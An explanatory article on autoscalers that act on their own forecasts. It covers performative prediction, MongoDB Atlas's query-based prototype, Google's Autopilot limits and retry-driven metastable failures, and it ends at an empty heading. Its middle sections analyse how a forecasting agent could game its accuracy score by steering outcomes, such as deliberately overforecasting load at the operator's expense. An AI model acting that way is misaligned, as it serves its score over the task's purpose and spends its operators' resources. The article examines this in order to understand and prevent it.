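# AI agents that act on their own forecasts in autoscaling and capacity planning

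## How a forecast changes what it predicts

Capacity planning means deciding ahead of time how much of something to have ready, such as servers for a website, power stations for a grid, or stock for a shop. It relies on forecasts, and software now does much of the forecasting and deciding. In cloud computing, the usual tool is an autoscaler, a program that automatically adds or removes computing capacity for a service. Some autoscalers only react to load that has already arrived, while others forecast the load and act before it arrives.

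When a system acts on its own forecasts, its actions affect some of the data it later learns from. In principle, it can therefore make its forecasts more accurate either by better anticipating what will happen or by changing what happens. Whether real systems ever do the latter, and whether they do it because doing so is rewarded, are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

### The loop

*How predictive scaling works*, a page in the user guide for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, describes a simple case. The customer picks a metric for the software to monitor. The software analyses up to 14 days of this data and forecasts the capacity needed for each of the next 48 hours. At the start of each hour, it launches servers if the forecast shows that more are needed. It keeps recording the metric and updates the forecast every six hours using the latest data. Servers launched because of one forecast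 can therefore affect the data used for the next one within hours.

How much this matters depends on whether the forecaster's own actions affect the metric. A metric they affect is called endogenous, and one they don't affect is called exogenous. For an autoscaler, the number of customer requests is usually exogenous, while the load on each processor is endogenous, because adding servers or using bigger ones reduces it. MongoDB (2026), a database company writing about its own autoscaler, gives the example of a database that would use 90% of its processor on one size of server and 60% on the next size up. If a forecast of 90% prompts the move to the bigger server, the recorded usage will be 60%, and the forecast will look wrong.

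Even the count of requests depends on capacity once capacity runs short because, as MongoDB notes, a saturated server holds back the customer's queries. Demand that goes unrecorded because capacity or stock ran out is called censored demand. If a bakery sells its last loaf at ten in the morning, its sales records leave out the people who came for bread at eleven. Similarly, a bank that lends according to a model's predictions may end up with data only on the loans it approved, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field.

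A forecast is self-defeating if it causes actions that stop it from coming true. For example, a navigation app reports that a road is clear, so drivers take it and clog it. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it causes actions that make it come true, as when word that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. In the first, a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. In the second, a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The second model is scored as more accurate, although its forecast led to the death. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's reasoning was sound if people or machines acted on the forecast.

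Predictive autoscaling is self-defeating on purpose. The reason for forecasting an overload is to prevent it.

### Can such a forecast come true?

In a thesis published in 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast issued with authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome it described, and that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the modern theory of this effect back to his objection and to two replies from 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events* and the other by Herbert Simon.

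The reply first distinguishes private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, which can alter events. If the outcome is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and R is the function that turns a published forecast into the outcome it leads to, then a public forecast f comes true when f = R(f). The graph of R, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge. If the graph has no jumps, it must touch or cross the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. A forecast at such a point is called self-consistent, or a fixed point, because it matches the outcome that follows after it is issued and others act on it. Public forecasts can therefore be correct even though, as Morgenstern argued, they change what they predict.

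The condition that the curve has no jumps matters here because capacity tends to come in fixed steps. Suppose, using MongoDB's figures again, that a program moves the database to the bigger server whenever it forecasts a load above 75%. Any forecast above 75% then leads to a load of 60%, and any forecast of 75% or less leaves the database where it is, with a load of 90%, so no forecast comes true. The curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it, and better statistics will not help a program that has to give a single figure for processor load.

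Even where a fixed point exists, a forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 argument requires the forecaster to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast, which real forecasters may never know. He also cites a 1964 extension by Rothschild, who added public forecasts to a model of farm prices and found that the price swung less and less until it settled if the forecasts were perfect, but never reached equilibrium if they were imperfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when forecasts are about uncertain outcomes, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

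AWS's autoscaling software starts in a "forecast only" mode, in which it makes forecasts but launches no instances, so that customers can check the accuracy before they switch to "forecast and scale". This is a fair test if scaling doesn't affect the metric being forecast. If scaling does affect it, the test doesn't show how accurate the forecasts will be once the software acts on them.

### Retraining on the last outcome

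Most systems do not solve for a fixed point. They retrain on whatever happened last and hope to end up somewhere sensible. The simplest case has one number to forecast and a straight-line effect:

outcome = 100 + b × forecast

The number b measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. When b is zero, the forecast does not affect the outcome. When b is negative, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy load leads the agent to add servers that relieve the load. We assume that each new forecast equals the last outcome.

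| b | Successive forecasts | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100, 50, 75, 62.5, 68.75 … | 66.7 (reached in the limit) |
| −1.2 | 50, 40, 52, 37.6, 54.9 … | 45.5 (never reached) |
| +0.5 | 100, 150, 175, 187.5, 193.75 … | 200 (reached in the limit) |

With b = −0.5, a forecast of 100 brings in enough capacity to cut the outcome to 50. The next forecast is 50, which brings in less capacity, and the outcome rises to 75. Each miss is half the size of the one before, and the forecasts settle near 66.7. With b = −1.2, each miss is a fifth larger than the last. The thirteenth retraining produces a forecast below zero, and if the software replaces negative forecasts with zero, its forecasts will alternate between 0 and 100 from then on. The log would appear to show highly unstable demand, even though nothing outside the system has changed.

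The retraining rule is partly at fault, because a self-consistent forecast also exists at b = −1.2, and a program that changes its forecasts more gradually can reach it. If each new forecast is the average of the last forecast and the last outcome, the forecasts run 50, 45, 45.5 and settle at about 45.5.

The word "self-fulfilling" tends to hide that such a forecast can still be too low. In the row for b = +0.5, the first forecast of 100 pushes the outcome up to 150. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in lending, where a prediction of high risk leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default even more likely, so the model turns out to have underestimated the risk.

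Knowing b would help, but past data may not reveal it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies a linear effect of this form. It shows that a model fitted to data gathered under one forecaster has an error under another that grows with the square of the effect's strength and with the squared distance between the two sets of forecasts. In the table, the outcome was 50 when the forecast was 100. If the forecast is changed to 50, the outcome is 75, so the forecast misses by 25, which is half of the 50-point change in the forecast.

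Mendler-Dünner and colleagues first propose storing the forecasts next to the outcomes, but this is not always enough. If a program always forecasts heavy load on Monday mornings, no amount of data will separate the effect of Monday from the effect of the forecast. Some random variation in the forecasts makes it possible to separate them. The researchers identify two other conditions that can also do this, one of which is that the forecasts come in discrete steps.

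### Stable and optimal models

Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory that dates from 2020, is the general study of predictions that change the distribution of the outcomes they predict. The source of the data depends on the model, whereas ordinary supervised learning assumes that the source is fixed. θ denotes the model's parameters (in the example above, θ is the forecast), and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data drawn from D.

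A model can be the best in two different senses. A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces. In symbols, θ* is stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)), where the data stay fixed as θ varies. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce, so it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with θ.

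If repeated retraining converges, it converges to a stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the central theorem on when this happens. Suppose the error curve has a curvature of at least γ, its slope changes by at most β per unit change in the data, and the data move by at most ε per unit change in the model. Then retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε is less than γ/β. For squared error and a single number, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of b, so b must lie between −1 and 1, the same limits at which the linear example changes its behaviour.

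An operator can easily check whether a model is stable by gathering data while it is running, refitting, and seeing whether the model changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the incoming data never contradict the model. Checking that a model is optimal is much harder. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this requires comparing every possible model on the data that model would produce, but the operator has seen data only from the models it has run.

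In the linear example, the stable forecast of 66.7 is also the most accurate one, because it has no error. The stable and most accurate forecasts differ when some error is unavoidable and the forecast affects how much. Suppose that b is −0.5 and that the load also fluctuates at random, with a variance of 3,000 − 30 × forecast for forecasts up to 100. The variance falls as the forecast rises because a higher forecast brings in more servers, and a service with more servers has a steadier load. The stable forecast is still 66.7, since that is the average load it leads to, and its expected squared error is the remaining variance, 1,000. A forecast of 73.3 lowers the average load to 63.3, so it is too high by 10, which adds 100 to the expected squared error. But it also reduces the variance to 800. The total of 900 is the lowest possible, so an agent that minimizes expected squared error would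 deliberately overestimate the average load.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a formula that shows where the gain comes from. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a candidate to replace it, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is the candidate's error on today's data, and reducing it is learning in the usual sense. The bracket is the change in error caused by the data moving, and reducing that is called steering. Going from 66.7 to 73.3 is worse as learning, because it raises the error on today's data from 1,000 to about 1,044. But steering lowers the error by about 144, which brings the total to 900.

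The score does not show whether a program gained a point by learning or by steering, but the result depends heavily on how the program learns. A program that refits to the latest record will stay at 66.7 indefinitely, because the average load in that record is always 66.7. One that tries different forecasts and keeps whichever scores best will drift up to 73.3, even if it has no theory of how its forecasts affect the servers.

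### From influence to manipulation

Three claims about a forecasting system tend to get mixed up, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the forecast changes the outcome. This is true whenever b is not zero, regardless of how anyone scores the forecast or what the system has learned. A navigation app's forecast can clog a road without anyone intending it. Kehrenberg and colleagues make this point when they distinguish their subject from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Families who buy books because a school's model counts the books in the home are gaming a measure, while drivers who follow the navigation app are only trying to get home.

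A stronger claim is that the score rewards the change. This can often be worked out on paper, as with the 900 and the 1,000 above. The answer depends on the scoring rule as much as on the world, and there is a separate literature on how to score a forecaster whose forecast affects the outcome. A score can also reward a forecast that the program never makes. In the example, the score favours 73.3 whichever program is running, but the program that refits never reaches it.

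The strongest claim is that the system makes the change because it is rewarded for doing so. From here on, "manipulation" means changing an outcome because the change improves one's forecast score or pay, against the purpose of the task. A change that serves the task's purpose is not manipulation. For example, some school districts in the United States predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and a prediction that fails because the help succeeded has served its purpose. Similarly, if an operator asks for a steady load and leaves the means open, a program that settles on 73.3 is doing its job. But if the operator asked how much load to expect and pays for servers based on the answer, the program is using the operator's money to make its own forecasting task easier.

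The reason for a high forecast is hard to establish. An engineer may have added a safety margin, or the system may have seen two weeks of unusual data, and the log would look much the same as if the system were manipulating the outcome. Changing only the reward helps to separate these explanations. If the forecasts come down once the system is no longer rewarded for steering the outcome, the reward was probably driving them. Researchers have run tests of this kind on learning algorithms in small artificial settings. Operators of live services seldom have reason to, and their records are mostly evidence about the weakest claim, that the forecast affected the outcome. The records sometimes cover how the score was calculated, but hardly ever why the system did what it did.

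## MongoDB Atlas: forecasting customer requests instead of processor load

MongoDB rents out databases through a cloud service called Atlas. Each customer's data sits on a replica set, a group of at least three servers with copies of the same data. The customer chooses a server size and pays by the hour. In 2023 the company built a prototype autoscaler designed to forecast the load on each replica set and change the server size ahead of time. MongoDB published an account of the prototype in April 2026, five months after customers began to receive a product that came out of the research.

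Forecasting is useful here because resizing is slow. Atlas takes one server offline, restarts it at the new size, waits for it to catch up on the writes it missed, and then does the same with the others, which takes about 15 minutes in total. The 2023 autoscaler reacted only to load that had already arrived, and it moved a replica set by one size at a time. *Predictive Scaling in MongoDB Atlas, an Experiment* (Humeau and Davis, 2024) says the autoscaler scaled up after an hour of overload, while MongoDB's later account says a few minutes. In both accounts, resizing starts when the servers are already overloaded, and severe overload can interfere with it.

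### What a model would learn from processor load

MongoDB's engineers ruled out forecasting processor load, even though the autoscaler tries to keep that load between 50% and 75%, because it would create what they call a "circular dependency". When the autoscaler acts on a forecast and prevents a spike, the recorded load makes the useful forecast look like a mistake.

Retraining the program on that record causes the damage. Suppose the replica set from the earlier example receives the same burst of queries every Monday at nine, which uses 90% of its processors on M40 servers or 60% on M50, the next size up. The program forecasts each Monday's load as the average of the previous three Mondays' loads, and uses M50 servers whenever the forecast is above 75%. Before the program starts, the load has reached 90% on M40 every Monday.

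| Monday | Forecast | Servers used | Recorded load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | M50 | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | M50 | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | M40 | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | M40 | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | M50 | 60% |
| 6 | 80% | M50 | 60% |
| 7 | 70% | M40 | 90% |

After two Mondays on the bigger servers, the model forecasts quiet Mondays. The replica set then stays on M40 and is overloaded for two Mondays, until the average load is high enough to trigger the move again. This pattern repeats every four weeks, and every forecast is off by at least 20 percentage points. Averaging over more weeks doesn't fix this. The forecast then stays around 75%, which requires about half of the recorded Mondays to be at 90%, so the replica set is still overloaded on about half of all Mondays.

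In this example, the number of queries is the same every Monday, whichever servers handle them, so a model that forecasts queries is right every week and the program has the same reason to use M50 each time. An engineer could instead keep processor load as the target and correct each reading for the server size in use at the time. But that requires knowing how much the size changes the load, and the prototype needed a separate model for that anyway.

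### From queries to a server size

The prototype forecast what MongoDB calls customer-driven metrics. These include queries per second, open connections, and the number of database items the servers scan to answer the queries, which is a rough guide to how demanding the queries are.

A long-term forecaster handles replica sets whose metrics follow regular cycles. It trains on several weeks of data, splits each metric into a slow trend, a daily cycle, a weekly cycle and a remainder, then projects the parts a few hours ahead and adds them up. This works only where the cycles exist. About a quarter of the replica sets had a strong daily cycle, and roughly another third had a weak one. Humeau and Davis give a median error for the query rate of 19% on replica sets with cycles and 71% on those without. For scanned items, the errors were 27% and 186%.

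The program therefore ignores the long-term forecaster when its recent error is large. If the forecaster predicted processor load instead, each spike the program prevented would count as a forecasting error, and the program would stop using the forecaster after preventing several spikes.

When the long-term forecast is unusable, a short-term forecaster takes over and extends the current trend, using only the last hour or two of data. It was more accurate than assuming no change 68% of the time, and its error was 29% lower. MongoDB concluded from the experiment that short-term trends are often better signals than daily and weekly cycles.

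The estimator, a regression model built from decision trees, predicts the processor load that a given demand would put on a given server size, so the planner can use the query forecast to choose a server. MongoDB trained it on 25 million samples from Atlas's records, each giving the demand, server size and processor load at one moment. The two figures in the Monday example are estimates of this kind. The planner picks the cheapest size that it expects to stay under 75% processor load for the next 15 minutes, which is M50 in that example. It can skip sizes in between, and it starts the move early enough for the new servers to be ready in time.

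In this design, the estimator has to account for the effect of the program's own actions on processor load, which is harder than forecasting the requests. It must estimate what load a database would have on servers it isn't using. This is a causal question, but the samples come from replica sets whose sizes the customers or the reactive autoscaler had chosen. If customers with heavy queries tend to choose bigger servers, the estimator may attribute differences between customers to differences between servers. This is difficult to rule out because MongoDB can't see its customers' queries or data.

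For about 45% of replica sets, the estimator's error was under 7%, which MongoDB considered good enough for precise scaling decisions. For another 42%, the estimates were rougher but still useful in extreme cases. The company excluded the remaining 13% from predictive scaling. Such estimates can be confirmed from past records only for instance sizes on which a replica set has run.

The engineers fit the prototype's forecasters and estimator to past data, and the planner follows a fixed rule, so no part of the prototype gets a better score by changing what customers do. MongoDB designed the prototype to guard against accidental influence rather than manipulation.

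### Testing an autoscaler against the past

To compare the prototype with the reactive autoscaler, MongoDB trained models on part of the 2023 history of 10,000 replica sets and estimated how the prototype would have performed during the rest. According to the 2026 account, MongoDB chose the replica sets at random. An earlier write-up on Davis's blog, emptysqua.re, adds that they all belonged to customers who had opted in to the reactive autoscaler, so the results may not hold for the many who hadn't.

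| Average over the test period | Prototype (estimated) | Reactive autoscaler |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 75% processor load | 18.6% | 32.1% |
| Under-use | 18.3% | 28.3% |
| Over-use | 0.4% | 3.8% |

The prototype would have saved 9 cents an hour on the average replica set, or about $790 a year. At the prices listed in the emptysqua.re write-up, an M50 costs 96 cents an hour more than an M40, so running an M40 instead of an M50 for a little over two hours a day would save the same amount.

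This test was a replay, which runs a new program against recorded events, so the prototype never controlled a server. Customers sent the recorded queries while the reactive autoscaler was running, and the test relies on the assumption that they would have sent the same queries to different servers. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) call this the exogenous trace assumption in *CausalSim*, and they found a case in video streaming where it led to the wrong answer.

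A streaming program picks the picture quality of each short chunk of video, partly according to how fast earlier chunks arrived. Researchers often test a new program by replaying recorded download speeds. But those speeds depend on the old program's choices, because a connection takes time to reach full speed and a small chunk may finish downloading before it does. Alomar and colleagues retuned one such program, and an ordinary replay predicted that its stall rate would be 1.34 times a rival's. On a live service, it was 0.7 times the rival's. Their own simulator avoided this error by using data from a trial that randomly assigned each viewer a program, so any systematic difference in download speeds between the groups had to come from the programs.

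The queries sent to a database probably depend less on its servers than download speeds depend on the streaming program, so this error is likely to be smaller for Atlas. The processor load in the replay is a bigger worry, because nobody recorded the load that a replica set would have had on servers it never used. The prototype's 0.4% over-use must therefore rest partly on estimates. If the same estimator is used to choose the server size and to check the result, an estimate that is too low will lead the planner to choose servers that are too small and will also hide the overload.

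A replay also never trains a program on the results of its own decisions. In the Monday example, processor load is 90% every Monday in the history, so a forecaster that predicts 90% each time would get a perfect score in a replay. Its forecasts go wrong only once the program controls the servers. Under future work, Humeau and Davis listed live simulations to validate the accuracy results.

*Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta introduced a new forecaster for its web services. For two weeks, the new forecaster ran alongside the old one without controlling anything. Engineers then let it handle 10%, 50% and finally all of the traffic. Like a replay, the first two weeks could not show what happens when the forecaster's decisions affect the data it trains on. The 10% stage could show this while limiting the harm from any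 problem.

### When a full server holds customers back

Both the prototype and its evaluation assume that customers send the same queries regardless of server size. This assumption fails when a server is saturated and holds queries back, an effect that MongoDB calls backpressure. A footnote in the 2024 slides qualifies the claim that the metrics are independent of server size with "(almost)".

Backpressure arises when an application waits for an answer before it sends its next query. Suppose an application has 100 connections and sends one query at a time on each. It can send up to 10,000 queries a second if each answer takes 10 milliseconds, but only 2,500 if overloaded servers take 40 milliseconds, however many people are waiting. The recorded query rate can therefore fall during an overload, and a model trained on this record will forecast too little demand.

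MongoDB's choice to forecast queries instead of processor load replaces a self-defeating forecast with one that can be self-fulfilling. If the forecast is too low, the replica set stays on small servers, which hold back queries, and the low query count then matches the forecast. The choice is still a good one, because processor load is misleading whenever the autoscaler prevents a spike, while the query count is misleading only when the autoscaler fails to prevent one. Over-use averaged only 3.8% under the reactive autoscaler, which suggests that saturation was uncommon, although an average can hide a few replica sets with long overloads.

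On dedicated clusters that run version 9.0 or later, MongoDB queues, slows down and prioritises operations during an overload. Another policy adjusts the rate at which an overloaded server accepts and rejects operations, according to MongoDB's documentation. MongoDB's *Scale your database with ease* presents this kind of protection as a way to give autoscaling time to add capacity. During an overload, MongoDB therefore partly controls how many operations its servers accept. A forecaster that counts only accepted operations would then underestimate demand, and one that counts every arrival might overestimate it if applications retry rejected queries.

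### Forecasts that only add capacity

The product's rollout began on 3 November 2025 (MongoDB, 2025). The product uses forecasts only to move replica sets to bigger servers. The reactive autoscaler moves them back down after a few hours of low load and also handles spikes that the forecasts miss. The customer's limits on server size still apply.

If a forecast is too high, the customer pays for a few hours of unneeded capacity. If it is too low, the reactive autoscaler adds capacity once the overload arrives, as it would have done without a forecast. This removes most of the danger of backpressure. A misleadingly low query count cannot shrink the servers, and it cannot keep them small for long because the reactive autoscaler responds to processor and memory use, not query count.

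Meta's autoscaler shows the risk of using forecasts to remove capacity as well as add it. It forecasts the work each service will handle in the next half hour and retrains on the latest data every cycle. Gao and colleagues report that it sometimes cut capacity too far in quiet periods, which raised the risk of a shortage when demand returned. The engineers then smoothed the forecasts and capped cuts at about 5% per cycle. Meta kept most of the benefit of scaling down, and the system as a whole saved an estimated 118,000 servers a day.

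MongoDB's stricter rule loses much of the prototype's benefit. In the replay, the average distance from the target fell by 13.5 points, 10 of which came from leaving less capacity idle. The saving of 9 cents an hour was for a program that moved replica sets both up and down. A product that keeps the existing reactive rules and only adds earlier scaling up probably costs customers slightly more than the reactive rules alone, in return for fewer slow periods. MongoDB's *Stay Ahead of the Spike* (2026) advertises savings, but only relative to paying for peak capacity all the time.

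It is also unclear whether the product still forecasts queries. MongoDB says its algorithms differ from the prototype's, and the 2026 announcement describes the input only as a cluster's "historical operational metrics", which could include processor load. Processor load would be an unsafe forecasting target even with the scale-up-only rule. In the Monday example, the program would still fail to scale up on half of the Mondays, and the reactive autoscaler would have to respond after the overload had begun.

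### Autoscalers that forecast processor load

Several cloud companies do forecast processor load, and Amazon's software can weaken the loop by forecasting the total load across all the servers in a group. Ten servers running at 30% each have a total load of 300, and so do five servers doing the same work at 60% each. Adding servers therefore lowers the load on each one without changing the total, and dividing the forecast total by the target load per server gives the number of servers needed. Microsoft's *Use predictive autoscale to scale out before load demands* describes a similar forecast, which customers can likewise use only to add machines.

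The total is exogenous only if the load per server is inversely proportional to capacity, and AWS's *Evaluate your predictive scaling policies* states this as an assumption. Suppose each server spends 5% of its processor time on housekeeping. Ten servers then add 50 percentage points to the total and five add only 25, so adding servers raises the number that the software is trying to forecast. MongoDB's example does not fit the assumption either. An M50 has twice as many processors as an M40, so a load of 90% should fall to 45%, but MongoDB gives 60%. Those numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why the company trained an estimator instead of dividing by the number of processors.

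Some of the loop remains, and it affects Amazon's own tool for evaluating forecasting policies. The tool compares a policy with what would have happened without it, and works best if the policy has controlled nothing during the evaluation period. If the policy has been launching servers, AWS warns that the findings are "likely to be biased", because the policy has already contributed to the recorded capacity.

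Google's autoscaler relies more on current readings. According to Google Cloud's *Scaling based on predictions*, it forecasts processor use from up to three weeks of history and recalculates every few minutes. If the current load is higher than the forecast, the autoscaler follows the current load. A forecast that is too low because earlier scaling worked well should therefore leave the group no worse off than a purely reactive autoscaler would, but the group would lose the benefit of adding capacity before load rises. Google also lets customers check how forecasting would have performed over the last seven days, but this replay has the same limitation as MongoDB's.

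Alibaba's database service forecasts processor use for the next 24 hours, but Alibaba Cloud's *Prediction-based auto scaling* tells customers to review each suggested upgrade and carry it out themselves. If they upgrade, the bigger server will lower the recorded processor use, and later forecasts will start from the lower figure. A lower forecast will not prompt anyone to undo the upgrade, because the service only suggests adding capacity.

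## Usage limits and retries: when load data record the scaler's own errors

When an autoscaler sets capacity too low, the recorded load can be lower or higher than real demand. A limit on a program's processor time or memory can hide demand above that limit, as a saturated database server does. But when an overloaded service fails to answer, clients often send the same request again, so the recorded load overstates what people asked for.

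### Limits that hide demand

*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sets such limits on Google's internal cloud. Google runs each service as a job made up of interchangeable copies called tasks, and each task has a processor limit and a memory limit. Engineers who set these limits by hand tend to ask for far more than the task needs, because a low limit can slow the task down or kill it. Autopilot sets the limits from the job's past usage instead. By 2020, the jobs it managed accounted for over 48% of resource usage across Google's machines.

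Google's cluster software, Borg, enforces a task's processor limit only when the machine is busy, and usage then stops at the limit. At quiet times the task can exceed its limit, so the usage record reflects its full need.

Suppose a web service needs 4 processor cores every afternoon, but its limit is 3 and its machines are too busy to give it more. Its recorded usage will be 3, so software that set each new limit to the highest recent usage would choose 3 again and never detect the need for a fourth core. The simpler of Autopilot's two methods adds a safety margin of 10–15%, or less for large limits. With a margin of 10%, the limit rises to 3.3, the service uses all of it, and the limit rises again to 3.63, 3.99 and 4.39. Usage then settles at 4, below the limit. The margin is meant to absorb growth, but it also shows whether the service would use more if it could.

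This test can fail if the limit follows average usage. Suppose the service needs 4 cores half the time and 2 cores the other half. Under a limit of 3, its recorded usage averages 2.5, so the next limit is 2.75 even with the margin. The limit keeps falling towards about 2.44, and each cut leaves more of the need unrecorded. Autopilot uses the average only for batch jobs, which do background work without strict deadlines. These jobs can do delayed work later, so it still appears in the usage record. For services that answer users, Autopilot uses the 90th or 95th percentile of usage, with busy periods weighted more heavily.

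Running out of memory is more serious, because the task cannot simply slow down. Under a hard memory limit, Borg kills any task that goes over, so the record contains no usage above the limit. Under a soft limit, a task may use more, and Borg kills it only if the whole machine runs short of memory. Autopilot switches all its jobs to soft limits, so the record usually includes usage above the limit.

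### How Autopilot picks a limit

The simpler method computes a statistic over recent usage, halving the weight of a memory reading every 48 hours. For most large jobs, the statistic is the 98th percentile of memory use, weighted by load. For jobs that can hardly tolerate being killed, it is the highest recent peak.

The other method borrows from machine learning. For each job, Autopilot runs many small models that differ in how quickly they discount old data and how large a safety margin they add. Each model scores every possible limit against the usage record, with penalties for readings above the limit, for readings below it, and for changing the limit. It then picks the limit with the lowest total penalty and adds its margin. Autopilot uses the model whose limits would have had the lowest penalties in the past, after adding a further penalty for switching models.

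Suppose a task's memory use peaks at 4 gigabytes in nine out of ten five-minute periods and at 7 in the other. Each peak above the limit adds 10 penalty points, each peak below it adds 1, and changing the limit adds none. A limit of 4 gets 10 points because one peak is above it. A limit of 7 gets 9 because nine peaks are below it, and a limit of 8 gets 10 because all ten are. The model picks 7 because it has the lowest total.

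Autopilot can compare limits, including ones that were never in force, because it can calculate from a usage record how each would have performed. Rzadca and colleagues contrast this with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner sees only the result of the option it chose. The one exception they name is when a limit turns out to be too small and Borg kills the task.

If the task in the example had been killed on reaching a hard limit of 6 gigabytes, the highest reading would be 6. A limit of 6 would then get a penalty of 9 points and a limit of 7 a penalty of 10, so the model would pick 6, the limit at which the task had just been killed. The published formulas have no separate term for kills. The safety margin still helps, since adding half a gigabyte would raise the limit to 6.5 and, after another kill, to 7. A more direct fix would be to record each kill as a reading above the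 limit, because a kill proves that the task needed more.

Google's engineers tuned Autopilot on saved usage records without correcting them for kills, because they considered kills rare and expected people to notice frequent ones easily in production. They accept an occasional kill as part of learning what a task needs, since the job's other tasks can usually take over its work.

### Unused memory and memory kills

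Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. They counted a job as badly affected on a given day if it lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was greater. Slack is roughly the share of a job's memory limit that the job leaves unused.

| | By hand, hard limits | By hand, soft limits | Autopilot, simpler method | Autopilot, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
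| Average slack | 60% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Kills per task per day | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Days on which a job was badly hit | 807 | 994 | 131 | 98 |

The machine-learning method leaves the least memory unused but kills more tasks than the simpler one. The designers intended the extra kills to fall on jobs that can tolerate them. The comparison was not randomised, and some owners may set limits by hand because Autopilot handles their jobs badly. The researchers therefore also followed 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot. Average slack fell from 75% to 20%, and the number of days on which a job had at least one kill fell from 348 to 48. Almost all of these jobs had hard limits before the move, so the change to soft limits probably explains part of the fall in kills.

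Slack alone is a poor measure because a limit that holds a program back also leaves little unused. Rzadca and colleagues point out that a limit of zero would score even better. When a memory limit is too low, the problem is visible because programs are killed for exceeding it. Processor throttling is harder to detect, and the published results concentrate on memory because kills are easy to measure.

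Autopilot's simpler method directly inspired the tool that adjusts limits in Kubernetes, the widely used open-source cluster software. Google later forecast the peak usage of whole machines so that it could promise tasks more total capacity than a machine has. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) reports that this raised usable processor capacity by 10–16%. Many newer autoscalers use neural networks, according to the review *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (Kumar, Verma and Buyya, 2026). But a better forecasting model cannot by itself recover demand missing from the record.

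Feedback about service quality can help. *BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoscaler that forecasts the number of requests and tracks how often the service has missed its target for speed or processor load. It adds spare capacity when misses accumulate too fast, so it can respond to a shortage even if usage looks normal. In simulations it met its targets in all 20 settings, compared with 16 for the standard Kubernetes autoscaler.

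### Retries that create demand

Liu and colleagues assume that their autoscaler cannot control the workload. Retries break this assumption because a service with too few servers receives more requests. A client typically resends a request if it gets no response within a fixed time, the timeout. If enough clients do this, the retries can keep a service overloaded after the original problem has gone. Bronson and colleagues (2021) named overloads that persist in this way "metastable failures" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*.

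*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other software cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out, clients retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the service is still overloaded.

The queue keeps the service from recovering, even though the service can complete 1,000 requests a second and users want only 700. Suppose the service takes requests in order of arrival, and each client gives up after two seconds and retries once. With its capacity cut to 600, the service falls behind by 100 requests every second. After 12 seconds, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait two seconds. From then on, new requests time out before they are answered, and their retries start to arrive two seconds later. If the interference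 lasts 20 seconds, about 6,200 requests are waiting when it ends, which is six seconds of work even at full capacity. The service now spends all its time on requests whose senders have given up, while the queue grows by 400 a second.

The service is certain to recover unaided only if it can keep up even when every attempt fails. With one retry, each request arrives at most twice, so the highest safe load is half the capacity of 1,000 requests a second, or 500. With three retries, it is 250. Huang and colleagues' general rule is to divide normal capacity by the largest factor by which the overload can multiply the load, then by the largest factor by which it can reduce capacity. Above that threshold, recovery depends on how severe the interference is and how long it lasts.

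In a test on a MongoDB database, Huang and colleagues found that small differences could decide whether the database recovered from a brief loss of capacity. The database received about 6,200 write requests a second, from a client that waited three seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers cut the main server's processor capacity by 80% for ten seconds. Traffic rose to about 20,000 requests a second, the number completed fell to about 600 a second, and the database did not recover. It did recover when the cut was 78%, when it lasted nine seconds, or when the load was about 30% lower.

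Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, mostly from public incident reports, and found that retries sustained more than half of them. Even so, such failures are rare. Amazon researchers say in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) that existing protections prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud.

### Amazon's backlog in October 2025

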